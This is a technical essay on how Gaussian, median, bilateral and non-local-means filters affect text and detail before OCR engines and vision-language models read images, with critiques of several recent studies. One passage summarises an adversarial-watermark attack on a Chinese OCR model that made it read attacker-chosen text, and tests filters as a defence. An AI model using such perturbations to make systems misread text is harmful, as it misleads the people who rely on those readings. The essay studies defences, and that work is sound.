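Noise weakens this advantage. When Gaussian noise of 20 steps is added to the same boundary, the three dark pixels still come first in the sorted list on the light side, so the median is the second-lowest of the six light values. It averages about 187, while the true value is 200. This is still closer than the Gaussian filter's average of 160, but the median is now biased. The one-pixel ink stroke, which the median erased on the clean image, now leaves a band three pixels wide and about 13 steps darker than the paper.

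Arias-Castro and Donoho (2009), in *Does median filtering truly preserve edges better than linear filtering?*, show that the median filter's advantage at edges largely disappears under heavy noise. For images made of smooth regions separated by sharp boundaries, the worst-case mean squared error of both the median and a moving average falls at best as n^(−2/3), where n is the image width in pixels. The noise level per pixel stays constant as n grows, and in their illustration its standard deviation equals the full height of the edge. The light and dark pixel values then overlap so much that the median of a window spanning the edge lies between the two levels, much as the average does.

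Even with equal rates, one filter's error on a given photograph can be smaller than the other's by a constant factor, and Arias-Castro and Donoho find that the median can do dramatically better when the noise is very weak. Black text under moderate noise is closer to that case. But the equal rates do make the median's reputation for keeping edges least reliable on the grainiest images, where someone is most likely to want a filter.

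They also propose running the median filter twice, first with a small window and then with a larger one, which improves the rate to n^(−6/7). The first pass reduces the noise enough for the second to preserve edges. For an image 1,000 pixels wide, their formulas imply window radii on the order of 3 and 19 pixels, leaving aside constant factors. The larger window would preserve the outline of a building but remove most printed text.

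### Contrast lost in fine print

For the Gaussian filter there is a formula that gives the loss for detail of any size. Think of a row of evenly spaced strokes as a wave in brightness that repeats every so many pixels. Its frequency f is the number of repeats per pixel, so strokes two pixels wide with two-pixel gaps repeat every four pixels and have f = 0.25. A full Gaussian filter multiplies the contrast of a wave by

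H(f) = exp(−2π²σ²f²).

With σ = 1 and f = 0.25, the exponent is −1.23 and 29% of the contrast remains. The exponent is proportional to the square of the frequency, so fine detail loses much more contrast than coarse detail. Doubling σ has the same effect as halving the width of the strokes.

| Width of strokes and gaps | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 pixel | 29% | 0.7% | under 0.1% |
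| 2 pixels | 73% | 29% | 0.7% |
| 3 pixels | 87% | 58% | 11% |
| 5 pixels | 95% | 82% | 45% |

These percentages describe the main wave in the pattern. The sharp borders of the strokes consist of still higher frequencies and fade sooner.

*Using Tesseract*, a guide to an open-source OCR program, recommends enough resolution for the thinnest strokes of the letters to be two pixels wide. A Gaussian blur with σ = 1 would remove about 70% of the finest contrast in print that only just meets this standard, but less than a fifth in a heading with five-pixel strokes on the same page. Someone who checked the filter by looking at the heading would therefore see little wrong.

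The 3 by 3 kernel blurs slightly less than a full Gaussian because it cuts off the tails. It leaves two-pixel strokes separated by two-pixel gaps with half their contrast. But it completely removes a pattern of one-pixel strokes and one-pixel gaps, because every window gives equal weight to 40 and 200, so every pixel becomes 120. A lone one-pixel stroke kept half its contrast under the same kernel. The loss of contrast therefore depends on the spacing between strokes as well as their width, which puts the narrow spaces inside small letters at risk.

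The median filter swaps the strokes and gaps in the crowded pattern. A window centred on a stroke contains one dark column and two light ones, so the result is 200. A window centred on a gap contains two dark columns and one light one, so the result is 40. The pattern keeps its full contrast, so measured sharpness would not fall, even though every line has moved by one pixel.

White noise contains all frequencies equally, so a Gaussian filter reduces it by cutting the same high frequencies that carry fine print. Whether a mark becomes easier to distinguish from the noise depends on its size and shape. The 3 by 3 kernel cuts noise to 0.375 of its standard deviation but leaves a one-pixel dot with only 0.25 of its contrast, so the dot becomes harder to distinguish. A long one-pixel stroke keeps 0.5 of its contrast, which improves its contrast-to-noise ratio by a third, and a two-pixel stroke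 keeps 0.75, which doubles the ratio. The real gains are smaller than these figures because the remaining noise forms soft blotches instead of independent dots. On a clean image, the filter only reduces each mark's contrast.

### Colour

Applying a filter separately to the red, green and blue values can create colours that were not in the image. If a one-pixel red line crosses a blue background, the Gaussian kernel mixes the two colours equally and turns the line purple. If the line is on a chart whose legend has a purple entry, a model could match it to the wrong series.

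The median filter has a similar problem. Suppose a one-pixel green line separates a red area from a blue one. In a 3×3 window centred on the line, three pixels are pure red, three are pure green and three are pure blue. Six of the nine values in each colour channel are therefore 0, so the median is 0 in every channel and the green line turns black.

Tomasi and Manduchi avoid false colours by using a single measure of the difference between two colours in the bilateral filter. They recommend distance in CIE-Lab, a colour space in which short distances match the differences people perceive. Red and blue are far apart there, so the filter does not average them. When they filtered the three channels separately, the pink-purple fringe in a photograph of a red jacket against blue sky became more pronounced.

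### Why filtering erases content

All three filters compute each output pixel from the brightness values in one window, so two identical windows always give the same output. A speck of dust on blank paper and a one-pixel decimal point can produce identical 3 by 3 windows, and no setting of a 3 by 3 filter can then remove the dust and keep the point.

The median filter can erase small dots even when the strokes around them survive. A decimal point of two by two pixels fills four places in the window centred on any of its pixels. The background fills the other five, so the median erases the point. A three by three point loses its corners and becomes a small cross. Print with two-pixel strokes could come through the filter looking almost perfect, but with 12.5 turned into 125. *Using Tesseract* recommends watching for numbers that tend to lose their decimal points, a sign that the cleaning is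 too strong.

A minus sign one pixel thick disappears like any other thin line, so −3 becomes 3. The median shortens a sign two pixels thick by one pixel at each end, because the pixels in the end columns have only four dark values in their windows. A sign six pixels long shrinks to four, which is probably still legible, but a second pass would shorten it again.

These errors are harder to notice than ordinary blur, which may make a number look doubtful. The number 125 looks valid, and nothing in the filtered image shows that a decimal point is missing.

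Charts also depend on thin lines. A 3 by 3 median removes a one-pixel curve, whether vertical, horizontal or diagonal, and may leave the thicker axes in place, so that a chart with two series appears to have one. In photographs, it removes a bird two pixels across against the sky, just as it removes a decimal point. That loss matters for "How many birds are there?" but hardly at all for "Where was this taken?"

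Tesseract, the program that the guide above covers, removes most of the text as noise when the lower-case x is less than about 8 pixels high. EasyRPA's *Evaluating and Enhancing Image Quality for OCR* quotes this warning from Tesseract's documentation.

The bilateral filter avoids most of these problems when the marks are dark, but it can blur faint ones. To smooth noise of 20 brightness steps, it must average pixels that differ by about 20 steps, and a pencil note, pale gridline or faint stamp may differ from the paper by the same amount. Lowering the filter's brightness scale helps preserve these marks but also leaves more of the noise.

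The bilateral filter also changes the texture of what it keeps. Paris and colleagues describe a "staircase effect", in which gradual shading breaks into flat steps, and repeated filtering leaves an image made almost entirely of flat patches. Tomasi and Manduchi's filtered photograph of onions has crisp outlines but no fine texture. Losing that texture doesn't matter for a question about the onions' shape, but it does for a question about whether a surface is rough or smooth.

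Bilateral filtering also lowered accuracy on clean images in practice, from 74.5% to 69.0%, when Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026) trained and tested an image classifier with it in *A combination of noise and bilateral filters achieve supralinear and scalable adversarial robustness in CNNs*. The images came from CIFAR-10, whose photographs are so small that a few pixels make up a large part of an object, so the loss on larger images could be quite different.

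### Filtering before or after resizing

Tomasi and Manduchi note that a filter's spatial scale must change with the size of the image to give equivalent results. Claude's standard setting reduces a photograph of 2000 by 1500 pixels to 1269 by 952, so a filter applied after the reduction would need about 63% of the spatial scale used on the original.

Suppose the photograph contains strokes three pixels wide with three-pixel gaps. A Gaussian filter with σ = 1 leaves 58% of their contrast if it runs on the original. After the reduction, the pattern repeats every 3.8 pixels instead of every 6, and the same filter leaves only 26%. Neither figure includes the contrast that the reduction removes. Lowering σ to 0.63 after resizing would restore the 58%, so the order of filtering and resizing makes little difference for the Gaussian filter if σ is scaled with the image.

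No such adjustment works for the median. For example, an image can be reduced to half its width and height by averaging two-by-two blocks of pixels. If it contains a two-pixel-wide stroke of value 40 that lines up with the blocks, running the median first keeps the stroke, and the reduction then narrows it to one pixel, still at 40. If the reduction runs first, it narrows the stroke to one pixel and the median then erases it. But if the stroke is shifted sideways by one pixel, each half shares a block with background, so reducing first produces a two-pixel-wide stroke of value 120, which the median keeps.

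Specks are a further reason to run the median before the reduction. The median works best when most of the values in its window are correct, and averaging first leaves a larger share of them wrong. If impulse noise has hit 3% of the pixels in a greyscale image, about 11.5% of the two-by-two blocks contain at least one bad pixel. Averaging each block into one pixel turns the black and white specks grey and raises the share of bad pixels from 3% to about 11.5%.

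The bilateral filter's brightness scale may also need to change if the image is reduced before filtering. Averaging blocks of four pixels halves the standard deviation of independent noise, so by the rule Paris and colleagues report, noise of 20 steps needs a scale of 39 before the reduction and about 20 afterwards. The order also affects specks. If the filter runs first, it leaves a black speck at 0, and the averaging then turns it into a grey pixel of 150. If the reduction comes first, the speck is already at 150 when the filter runs, close enough to the background for a scale of 25 to raise it to about 164.

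A tester who shrinks the image first therefore has to choose the filter settings on the reduced image, and should separately check whether a median filter would have damaged the original less.

| Filter | Removes | Keeps | Needs tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | Much of the independent noise, along with the contrast of fine detail; it only spreads out specks | Large shapes and gradual shading | Spatial scale and window size, in proportion to the size of the image |
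| Median, 3 by 3 | Isolated specks, one-pixel strokes, and dots up to two by two pixels | Straight edges and strokes at least two pixels wide, except at their ends | Window size, and whether it runs before or after resizing |
| Bilateral | Small differences in brightness, including weak noise, fine texture and faint marks | Dark strokes and strong edges, but also black specks | Brightness scale, to match the noise; spatial scale and window size |

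## Cleaning images of text before they are read

On documents, smoothing is usually only the first step. OCR software has long removed noise, raised local contrast, sharpened edges, and then binarised the image, making every pixel black or white. Versions of this sequence are still in use. *InscriptionOCR* (2026) processes pictures of inscriptions with Gaussian blur, thresholding, and repeated thickening and thinning of the marks. *From Pixels to Structure* (2026) applies a bilateral filter and then a contrast boost before small vision-language models extract data from documents.

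### What each step assumes

Denoising assumes that the noise is smaller or fainter than the writing. Decimal points and pencil marks break that assumption.

The usual way to raise local contrast is contrast-limited adaptive histogram equalisation (CLAHE). It divides the image into tiles and, within each tile, spreads apart the brightness values that many pixels share. Writing in a shadowed corner then gets about as much contrast as writing in good light. In a tile of blank paper, this would amplify noise, so a "clip limit" restricts the stretching. In OpenCV's version, a limit of 4 lets the difference between two adjacent brightness values grow roughly fourfold. CLAHE works badly if most of the contrast in a tile comes from stains or paper grain rather than ink.

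Sharpening usually means unsharp masking, which blurs a copy of the image, subtracts it from the original and adds the difference back to the original. With a 3 by 3 Gaussian kernel, this darkens the faint pencil line from 180 to 170 and brightens the background pixels beside it from 200 to 205, so the contrast between them rises from 20 steps to 35, or by 75%. The same operation increases independent noise by 77%, so sharpening helps only if an earlier step has removed most of the noise.

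Binarisation with a single threshold for the whole page fails when part of the page lies in shadow, so adaptive thresholding sets each pixel's threshold to the average brightness around it, minus a constant. "Adaptive Gaussian" thresholding gives nearby pixels more weight in that average. The Gaussian weights only set the threshold, so the output is still pure black and white, unlike that of a Gaussian blur.

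Suppose binarisation turns a pixel black when it is more than 10 steps darker than its surroundings. On blank paper with noise of 20 steps, about 31% of the pixels turn black. If a 3 by 3 Gaussian filter first reduces the noise to 7.5 steps, only about 9% do. But the filter also lightens the faint pencil line to 190, so fewer than half of the line's pixels still turn black.

Some scripts are especially vulnerable to this. Several Arabic letters differ only in the number or position of their dots, so a cleanup step that removes a dot as a speck changes the letter. *When Do VLMs Help Arabic Manuscript OCR?* (2026) tests whether cleaning makes a Qwen model miss dots, diacritics or thin connecting strokes. The model reads lines of historical handwriting in eight versions, from the raw image through single cleanup steps to the full chain.

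### Sixteen filter settings and one OCR engine

In *Whispering to a Blackbox*, Samandarov, Ismoiljonov and colleagues (2026) tested many of these steps separately. They generated images of text, each 96 by 304 pixels, and degraded them with blur, noise, JPEG compression, elastic distortion, and changes to stroke thickness, brightness and contrast. They then ran EasyOCR, an open-source OCR engine, on the images without changing its weights.

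Their measure is the character error rate: the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to correct a transcription, divided by the length of the true text. These are averages over 10,000 images:

| Operation | Mean character error rate | Change |
|---|---|---|
| CLAHE, clip limit 4 | 0.7142 | −0.058 |
| CLAHE, clip limit 8 | 0.7281 | −0.044 |
| CLAHE, clip limit 2 | 0.7323 | −0.040 |
| None | 0.7724 | |
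| Unsharp masking, three strengths | 0.7816 to 0.7875 | +0.009 to +0.015 |
| Bilateral filter, three strengths | 0.7846 to 0.7898 | +0.012 to +0.017 |
| Adaptive mean thresholding | 0.8573 | +0.085 |
| Adaptive Gaussian thresholding | 0.8933 | +0.121 |

The bilateral filter did slightly more harm at each increase in strength. One likely reason is that noise was only one of several kinds of damage. The filter may have raised scores on the noisy images and lowered them more on the blurred ones, but Samandarov and colleagues do not break the scores down by type of damage. The 16 settings include neither a median filter nor a plain Gaussian blur.

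Both forms of thresholding did far more harm than any other operation. EasyOCR's average confidence score also fell, from 0.32 to 0.18 or 0.19. But each operation ran alone, so thresholding worked on images that still had all their noise, where it should do worst. The test therefore doesn't show how well the complete chain would do.

The baseline error rate of 0.77 is a bigger problem, because it means a ten-letter word needs almost eight corrections. An empty transcription has an error rate of exactly 1, so the averages can't show whether EasyOCR returned nothing for most of the images and read the rest fairly well, or read nearly all of them badly. Either way, results on text this badly damaged are a poor guide to results on a slightly grainy scan. Without scores on clean text, there is also no way to work out how common damaged images would have to be for CLAHE to be worth using.

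### A preprocessor trained on the engine's own scores

Samandarov and colleagues argue that the usual filters make an image clearer to people, while an OCR engine may depend on different features. They call 0.7142 the "ceiling" on the score such filters can reach. But it is the best score from the 16 settings they tried one at a time, and a combination might well score higher.

Their alternative, the Whisperer, is a network that edits the pixels so that EasyOCR makes fewer mistakes. It is built like a diffusion model, a network that learns to turn random noise into an image in small steps. Training has four stages:

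1. The network learns to remove random noise from 30,000 clean images of text, which teaches it what text normally looks like.
2. It learns to produce the clean image from a degraded one.
3. The half-trained network processes 5,000 new images, with five random starting points for each and five steps from each starting point. EasyOCR reads all 125,000 results. Where a result happens to be easier to read than the degraded original, the researchers keep the pair, which leaves about 1,000 pairs. The network then trains to reproduce these lucky improvements.
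4. The network practises on about 225,000 more images, with a reward equal to (1 − character error rate) × EasyOCR's confidence.

The finished network edits an image in five steps. It reduced the mean error rate from 0.7724 without preprocessing to 0.6905, which is 2.4 percentage points lower than with the best CLAHE setting. A network that learned from the reward alone, without the earlier stages, reached only 0.720 after 100 hours of GPU time. Samandarov and colleagues describe this as barely beating CLAHE, but in their table it is slightly worse.

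The gain is probably real for this engine and these images, but it is modest, and a ten-letter word still needs about seven corrections. The Whisperer was also trained on the same kinds of damage used in the test, an advantage that CLAHE did not have. Samandarov and colleagues note that it learned to boost overall contrast much as CLAHE does. They did not test CLAHE combined with any other step, so it is unclear how much of the remaining gain requires a trained network. Three of the four researchers work for the company verido.ai, and the team was testing its own method, so an independent replication would be useful.

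They also describe the edits as imperceptible, because no pixel may change by more than 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. But their formula applies this limit to each step separately, so a pixel could change by 0.5 over five steps. On a scale from 0 to 255, that is enough to darken light grey paper from 200 to about 72.

The test included no vision-language model. Edits tuned to EasyOCR may not help another model read the text, and training a new Whisperer for that model would take 125,000 readings in the third stage and more than 600,000 in the fourth. Training also requires the true text of every image, which is easy to supply for generated images but laborious for real scans.

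### Two earlier tests

Two older studies of OCR engines are worth knowing mainly for how easy their results are to misread. Chen and Xu (2020), in *Attacking Optical Character Recognition (OCR) Systems with Adversarial Watermarks*, hid adversarial perturbations inside faint watermarks. They wanted a Chinese OCR model to read a sentence of their choosing, such as "drive on the right" where the image said "drive on the left". They computed the perturbations with full access to the model but without taking any filter into account, and then tried several ways of cleaning the 158 attacked images:

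| Cleaning step | Model reads the attacker's text | Model misreads the text in any way |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 61.4% |
| Gaussian blur, 3 by 3 | 48.1% | 52.5% |
| Median filter, 3 by 3 | 1.3% | 98.7% |
| Removing the watermark and filling the gap | 0% | 100% |

Chen and Xu point out that the median filter made the text unreadable to the model, although it would look like an almost perfect defence from their first column of figures alone. Chinese characters pack many thin strokes into a small space, and a median filter erases thin strokes. Filling in the watermark failed for a similar reason, because it also removed the letters underneath. The Gaussian blur was the only one of these steps that helped, raising the share of sentences read correctly from about 39% to 47%.

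Chen and Xu did not report how well the model read unattacked text after filtering. But after median filtering, its misreading rate was above 95% for all five of their attacks, so the filter itself very probably caused the misreadings.

In *Comparison of Image Preprocessing Techniques for Vehicle License Plate Recognition Using OCR*, Tavares (2024) ran EasyOCR on photographs of Brazilian number plates. EasyOCR read 71.7% of the plates correctly in the unprocessed images and 70.75% after a bilateral filter. Greyscale conversion and CLAHE also gave 70.75%. The bilateral filter raised the average processing time from 7.26 to 9.18 seconds.

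This is weak evidence that filtering does harm. Tavares does not state the number of plates, but the two percentages match 76 and 75 correct readings out of 106, so the difference could be a single plate. Several references list placeholder names such as "A. B. Author", which makes the rest of the paper less trustworthy. At most, the study suggests that these filters brought no large benefit. CLAHE's failure to repeat its success on the synthetic text is plausible, since number plates already have strong contrast.

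### Restoring the words themselves

Another approach is to redraw the damaged text. General restoration networks, which estimate a clean version of any degraded image, are bad at this because they model the shapes of strokes but not which letters belong in a word. Text-aware restoration gives the network the missing words as guidance.

*Unified Diffusion Transformer for High-fidelity Text-Aware Image Restoration* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2025) presents UniT. A vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL with 7 billion parameters, first reads the degraded image and passes its reading to a diffusion model, which redraws the image over 40 steps. Meanwhile, a small OCR module reads the text from the diffusion model's internal vectors. At steps 10 and 20, the vision-language model receives the degraded image again with the latest OCR reading and can correct its earlier answer. In one example, it first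 read the number 211 as 104, changed this to 210 when it received the OCR reading, and corrected it to 211 at the second correction step.

Kim and colleagues tested the system on degraded photographs that each have a high-quality counterpart. A separate text-reading model then tried to find and read every word in the system's output. They scored its readings with F1, which combines the share of readings that are correct with the share of the true words it found.

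| Image given to the text-reading model | F1 |
|---|---|
| Degraded photograph, not restored | 47.1 |
| Restored, no text guidance | 48.0 |
| Restored, guided by the OCR module alone | 48.1 |
| Restored, guided by the vision-language model alone | 51.2 |
| Restored, guided by both | 53.8 |
| Restored, guided by the true text | 59.7 |
| High-quality photograph | 74.5 |

Redrawing the picture without guidance gained about one point. OCR guidance alone barely helped, but it added 2.6 points when the vision-language model could use it to check its own reading. Even with the true words supplied, restoration closed less than half the gap to the high-quality photograph, so drawing letters legibly is a separate problem from knowing which letters are right.

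The text-reading model used to evaluate these images has the same design as UniT's OCR module, which might have favoured UniT. A second model with a different design gives much the same result, a rise from 42.6 to 49.8.

Eight of the nine general restoration networks in the comparison made the text harder to read than in the untouched photograph. One of them, SeeSR, produced more shapes that looked like text, but fewer of them were the right words. The share of text regions that the judge could find rose from 52% to 62%, while the reading score fell from 47.1 to 40.3.

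When the vision-language model's guidance is wrong, the diffusion model can draw the wrong word with crisp edges. On 1,000 severely degraded images, the vision-language model read the text exactly right in 27% of cases and wrong in 61%. After such an error, a person who compares a transcription with the restored image may find that the two match, because both come from the same wrong guess. Another vision-language model reading the restored image would also be partly reading the first model's guess. Kim and colleagues did not test a vision-language model as the final reader, so it is unknown whether one would do better with the restored image or the original.

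### Fluent transcriptions that are wrong

Vision-language models can replace unlikely words with likely ones even when the image is sharp. Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* using deliberate misspellings. They took 1,455 documents in English, Chinese and Korean and changed about 5% of the characters in each, by scrambling letters within a word or substituting random or similar-looking characters. They then rendered the pages cleanly and asked 15 systems to transcribe them. The right answer is the misspelled text, so a system that turns "prbolem" into "problem" has made an error.

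On English pages with scrambled words, the systems differed widely:

| System | Errors on original pages | Errors on the unaltered words of scrambled pages | Share of errors on scrambled words that restored the usual spelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesseract (traditional OCR) | 0.40% | 0.57% | 0% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.35% | 0.41% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.73% | 2.45% | 24% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.35% | 2.18% | 27% |
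| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.40% | 2.93% | 31% |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 1.34% | 7.89% | 46% |
| olmOCR-2-7B (specialised in OCR) | 0.42% | 3.76% | 59% |

The last column is a share of errors, although Lee and colleagues describe it in places as a share of words. olmOCR-2 got only 4.8% of the scrambled words wrong, so it silently corrected about 2.8% of them. InternVL3.5 had the highest rate of silent correction, at just under 5% of scrambled words.

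There were far more errors on unaltered words than on scrambled ones. An average English page has 599 words, of which about 44 were scrambled. Qwen3-VL-4B made fewer than two errors on those 44 words and about 16 on the other 555, compared with about two on 555 words from an original page. It is unclear why the errors spread. Lee and colleagues suspect that they share a cause with the rewriting, since systems that rewrote more also tended to make more errors elsewhere.

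In a further experiment, they highlighted one word on each of 500 pages and asked Qwen3-VL-4B to read only that word. The model restored the usual spelling for 4.9% of scrambled words and 6.0% of words with similar-looking letters, but for none with random letters. It did so for 10% of six-letter scrambled words (only 7 of 70) and for none with eight or more letters. The model gave more attention to scrambled words than to correctly spelled ones, so it was not simply overlooking them. It restored the usual spelling when its internal vectors stayed close to those for the correctly spelled word.

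This is why a fluent transcription is poor evidence of a faithful one. When the image is ambiguous, the words already written can determine the next one, so the result reads well whether or not it matches the page. Every page in this test was fully legible, so the evidence against the usual spelling was always visible. Blur or an overly strong filter would remove some of that evidence, for instance by closing the small gap that separates a c from an e. This would probably make rewriting more common, although Lee and colleagues did not test degraded scans. They also did not alter any numbers, where fluency is no help.

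Testers who judge a cleanup step only by whether the output makes sense may prefer the setting that forces the model to guess most. They need a reference transcription that keeps the original's spelling mistakes, because if they score against a corrected one, words the model has silently rewritten will count as accurate.

Instructing Qwen3-VL-4B not to correct anything reduced its word error rate on scrambled pages from 2.33% to 1.73%, but raised it on original pages from 0.29% to 0.66%. The instruction therefore lowers the overall error rate only if more than about 38% of the pages contain as many misspellings as the scrambled ones.

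Traditional OCR engines can provide a second reading. Tesseract restored none of the scrambled English words to their usual spelling, so a person can check the places where its reading differs from a vision-language model's. This works less well in other languages, as Tesseract misread 40% of the words on the original Korean pages.

The person checking the transcription also needs the original image to compare it with. *RaV-IDP* (2026), a system for extracting data from documents, straightens and binarises degraded scans before it looks for text blocks and tables. It then crops each one from the untouched page and stores the crop as the reference for every later check, so the checks can still catch transcription errors caused by the cleanup erasing a mark.

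## Denoising filters in front of a vision-language model

Researchers have tested cleanup steps on OCR engines more often than on vision-language models. The direct evidence for questions about ordinary pictures comes mainly from two small studies. Neither shows how a plain Gaussian, median or bilateral filter affects accuracy on noisy images.

The possible gain is also limited. In *Latent Denoising Improves Visual Alignment in Large Multimodal Models* (2026), the strongest noise lowered an open LLaVA model's accuracy on GQA, a benchmark of questions about photographs, from 61.9% to 57.4%. A filter that recovered all of this loss but lowered accuracy on clean images by 2 points would raise overall accuracy only if more than about 31% of the images were that noisy. Retraining the model with the paper's method raised accuracy to 63.5% on clean images and 60.4% on noisy ones.

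### One question, three versions of the image

Arif and colleagues tested whether filtering reduces hallucinations, which are statements that the image does not support. They used the first 1,000 samples of HaloQuest, a benchmark of visually complex images with questions and reference answers, and added no noise to the images. They asked the model each question three times, once with the original image, once with a copy filtered by a 15 by 15 median filter, and once with an edge-enhanced copy.

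A tool called SelfCheckGPT then compared each answer with the reference answer. Its network computes one number for agreement, a, and one for contradiction, c. The score is exp(c) / (exp(a) + exp(c)), which runs from 0 for full agreement to 1 for full contradiction.

| | Untouched | Median copy | Edge-enhanced copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average contradiction score | 0.307 | 0.301 | 0.334 |
| Single best version, all 1,000 questions | 290 | 311 | 260 |
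| Single best, object questions (593) | 172 | 194 | 150 |
| Single best, counting questions (415) | 120 | 120 | 111 |
| Single best, colour questions (289) | 77 | 94 | 75 |

In the other 139 cases, at least two versions tied for the lowest score. The counts for each question type add up to more than 1,000 because many colour questions also count as object questions.

On average, the median-filtered copies scored only 0.006 better than the untouched images, as if six in every 1,000 answers had changed from full contradiction to full agreement.

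The paper's headline result is much larger, a 44.3% reduction in hallucination, from 0.307 to 0.171. Arif and colleagues got it by keeping whichever of the three answers had the lowest hallucination score for each question. The 44.3% reduction is the most any selector could achieve with these three sets of answers. Computing the score requires the reference answer, so the method cannot run on a question without a known answer.

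Even that bound may not reflect any benefit from the filters, because language models often give different answers when asked the same question twice. Suppose a model always gets the same sixth of the questions wrong, and has a one-in-six chance of getting each of the others wrong. If a wrong answer scores 1 and a right one 0, the average score is 0.306. Asking each question three times about the same unaltered image and keeping the best answer lowers the average to 0.171, almost exactly the published result. Arif and colleagues did not run this control.

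How often each version was best also fits this explanation. If the three versions were interchangeable, each would be best on about 287 of the 861 questions that had a single best version. Chance alone would produce differences at least as large as the observed ones about one time in ten.

The paper's abstract describes a selector that chooses the version by question type and so would need no reference answer. Based on the table, the median copy seems the best choice for object and colour questions. For the 516 object questions with a single best version, always choosing the median copy would be right 38% of the time, compared with 33% for a random choice. Arif and colleagues give no average score for selecting by question type.

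Some of the wins are also meaningless. When asked how many jellyfish were in a picture of two, the model answered "one" for all three versions. The untouched image scored 0.998 and the median copy 0.999, so the untouched image won with the same wrong answer. In another example, the model declined to describe a man's hair in the median copy, and the refusal scored 0.993, as if it had named the wrong colour. The score doesn't allow for answers that neither agree with the reference nor contradict it.

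The table also lists 207 questions in total on which the edge-enhanced copy scored better than the untouched image, but 234 among the object questions alone, which is impossible. This is probably a misprint, but it makes the other counts harder to trust.

It is unclear which model processed the images. Arif and colleagues name GPT-3.5, which accepts only text. One of its answers begins "The image analysis does not provide any information", which would make sense if another program had first converted the image to a text description.

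The filters may not have worked as intended either. The blending formula, 1.5 × original − 0.5 × filtered, sharpens the "noise-reduced" copy but would make the edge-enhanced copy, whose filter is the Laplacian, too bright. In its simplest form, the Laplacian adds a pixel's four direct neighbours and subtracts four times the pixel itself, which gives 0 wherever the brightness is constant. A flat background of 200 would therefore become 1.5 × 200 − 0 = 300, which the image format cuts off at 255. A pencil line of 180 on that background would become 250, so its contrast would shrink from 20 steps to 5. If the code matched the formula, the "edge-enhanced" images were 50% brighter than the originals, with all their light areas clipped to white. This could explain why they scored worst.

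At best, then, the study shows that one kind of sharpening made little difference on clean images. It has no bearing on noisy ones.

### Non-local means on 30 images

The second study, *Multimodal Large Language Model (MLLM) Noise Resistance* (2025), is a preprint without peer review that tested LLaVA and OpenAI's GPT-4o with 30 image prompts. Its author did add noise (Gaussian, salt-and-pepper or speckle), then cleaned the images with OpenCV's fast version of non-local means. The author expected the denoising to help but found that it generally hurt.

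Non-local means averages pixels whose surroundings look alike, even when they are some distance apart. To clean a pixel p, the filter compares the small patch around p with the patch around every pixel q in a larger search area. The output is

N(p) = (1/Z) Σ exp(−D(p, q) / h²) I(q),

where I(q) is the brightness at q, D(p, q) is the mean squared difference between the two patches, and Z is the sum of the weights. The strength h sets how different two patches may be before the filter ignores the match. The bilateral filter compares single pixels, so noise in one pixel can upset the comparison. A patch of 7 by 7 pixels contains 49 values, which makes the comparison much more reliable.

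The effect on small marks is easiest to see on a light background of 200. With patches of 7 by 7, a search area of 21 by 21 and h = 20, the formula gives these results on an image without noise:

| Mark | Original value | After non-local means |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated one-pixel speck | 0 | 196 |
| Dot of two by two pixels | 0 | about 20 |
| Long one-pixel ink stroke | 40 | 40 |
| Long one-pixel pencil stroke | 180 | 199 |

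Non-local means both removes the speck and keeps the ink stroke, unlike the 3 by 3 Gaussian, median and bilateral filters. Every point on the stroke has 20 others in the search area with identical surroundings, so the filter averages ink with ink. The speck has no such matches, but neither does a one-pixel decimal point, so that disappears too. The pencil stroke also disappears, because its patches differ too little from blank paper.

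On blank paper, the same setting would reduce Gaussian noise of 20 steps to about 1.5, while the 3 by 3 Gaussian filter leaves 7.5. But the result depends heavily on h. Two blank patches with noise of 20 steps have a mean squared difference of about 800, so each match gets a weight of about 0.14 at h = 20. At h = 3, OpenCV's default, the weight is practically zero and the noise stays.

This makes non-local means a poor choice for two of the three noises in the study. When salt-and-pepper noise corrupts 10% of the pixels, a 7 by 7 patch contains about five specks, and their positions differ from patch to patch. Few patches therefore match, and most black specks stay nearly black even at h = 20. Speckle noise is proportional to brightness, so no single h suits both light and dark areas. A noise level that shifts light paper by 20 steps shifts dark ink of value 40 by only 4.

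The negative result may therefore reflect a mismatch between filter and noise, or it may be chance, since each of the 30 answers is worth 3.3 percentage points. The smallest harm a conventional 5% significance test could detect is six answers changing from right to wrong with none changing the other way, a loss of 20 points. Running two models and several types of noise on the same 30 prompts adds some evidence, but less than new images would. The author recommends larger samples but also advises users to avoid traditional denoisers altogether, and 30 prompts are far too few to support that advice.

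### Denoising by other means

A larger test used trained denoising networks instead of fixed formulas. *Enhancing Vision Language Corruption Robustness using Cross-Distribution & Prompted Denoisers* (2026) applied 18 corruptions to images and 18 to the wording of questions, then cleaned the image, the question or both for five models. Its abstract reports an overall accuracy gain of up to 5.5%. But LLaVA-1.6, InstructBLIP and Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with only the question cleaned. Janus-Pro and Idefics2 did best with both cleaned.

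After the best network had removed Gaussian or impulse noise, pixels differed from the clean image by about 8 steps out of 255, compared with about 29 for elastic distortion. Poor denoising is therefore not an obvious explanation, at least for noise. However, the best setting was chosen across all 18 corruptions together, so cleaning may have helped all five models on noisy images while harming some of them on distorted ones. For example, cleaning helped Gemini 2.0 Flash on rain but hurt it badly on elastic distortion.

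*Clustering and Token Denoising for Faster and More Robust VLMs* (Rossigneux, Kucher and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that cleans the image tokens instead of the pixels. It groups the 576 tokens that LLaVA-1.5 computes from an image, keeps one from each group and moves it towards the group's average. If v is the token and c the average, the new token is c + α(v − c), where α is between 0.1 and 0.95 and decreases as v gets further from c. Like non-local means, the method averages similar elements, but it needs access to the model's internals, so it is not preprocessing.

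The effect is small when the model keeps 144 tokens. With salt-and-pepper noise on 10% of the pixels, the method scored 0.320 on the benchmark MM-Vet, compared with 0.301 to 0.308 for three methods that discard tokens without denoising the rest. MM-Vet has only 218 questions, so the lead over the best of these is equivalent to fewer than three questions. The method had no advantage under the strongest Gaussian noise. Rossigneux and colleagues did not include a pixel filter in the comparison, and a median filter that takes a fraction of a second might have done as well on the salt-and-pepper noise.

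### What classifiers suggest

Filters have been studied for longer on image classifiers, which only have to name the main object. *Cloud-based Image Classification Service Is Not Robust To Simple Transformations* (2019) recommended a Gaussian filter for Gaussian noise and a median filter for salt-and-pepper noise, neither of which requires changing the classifier.

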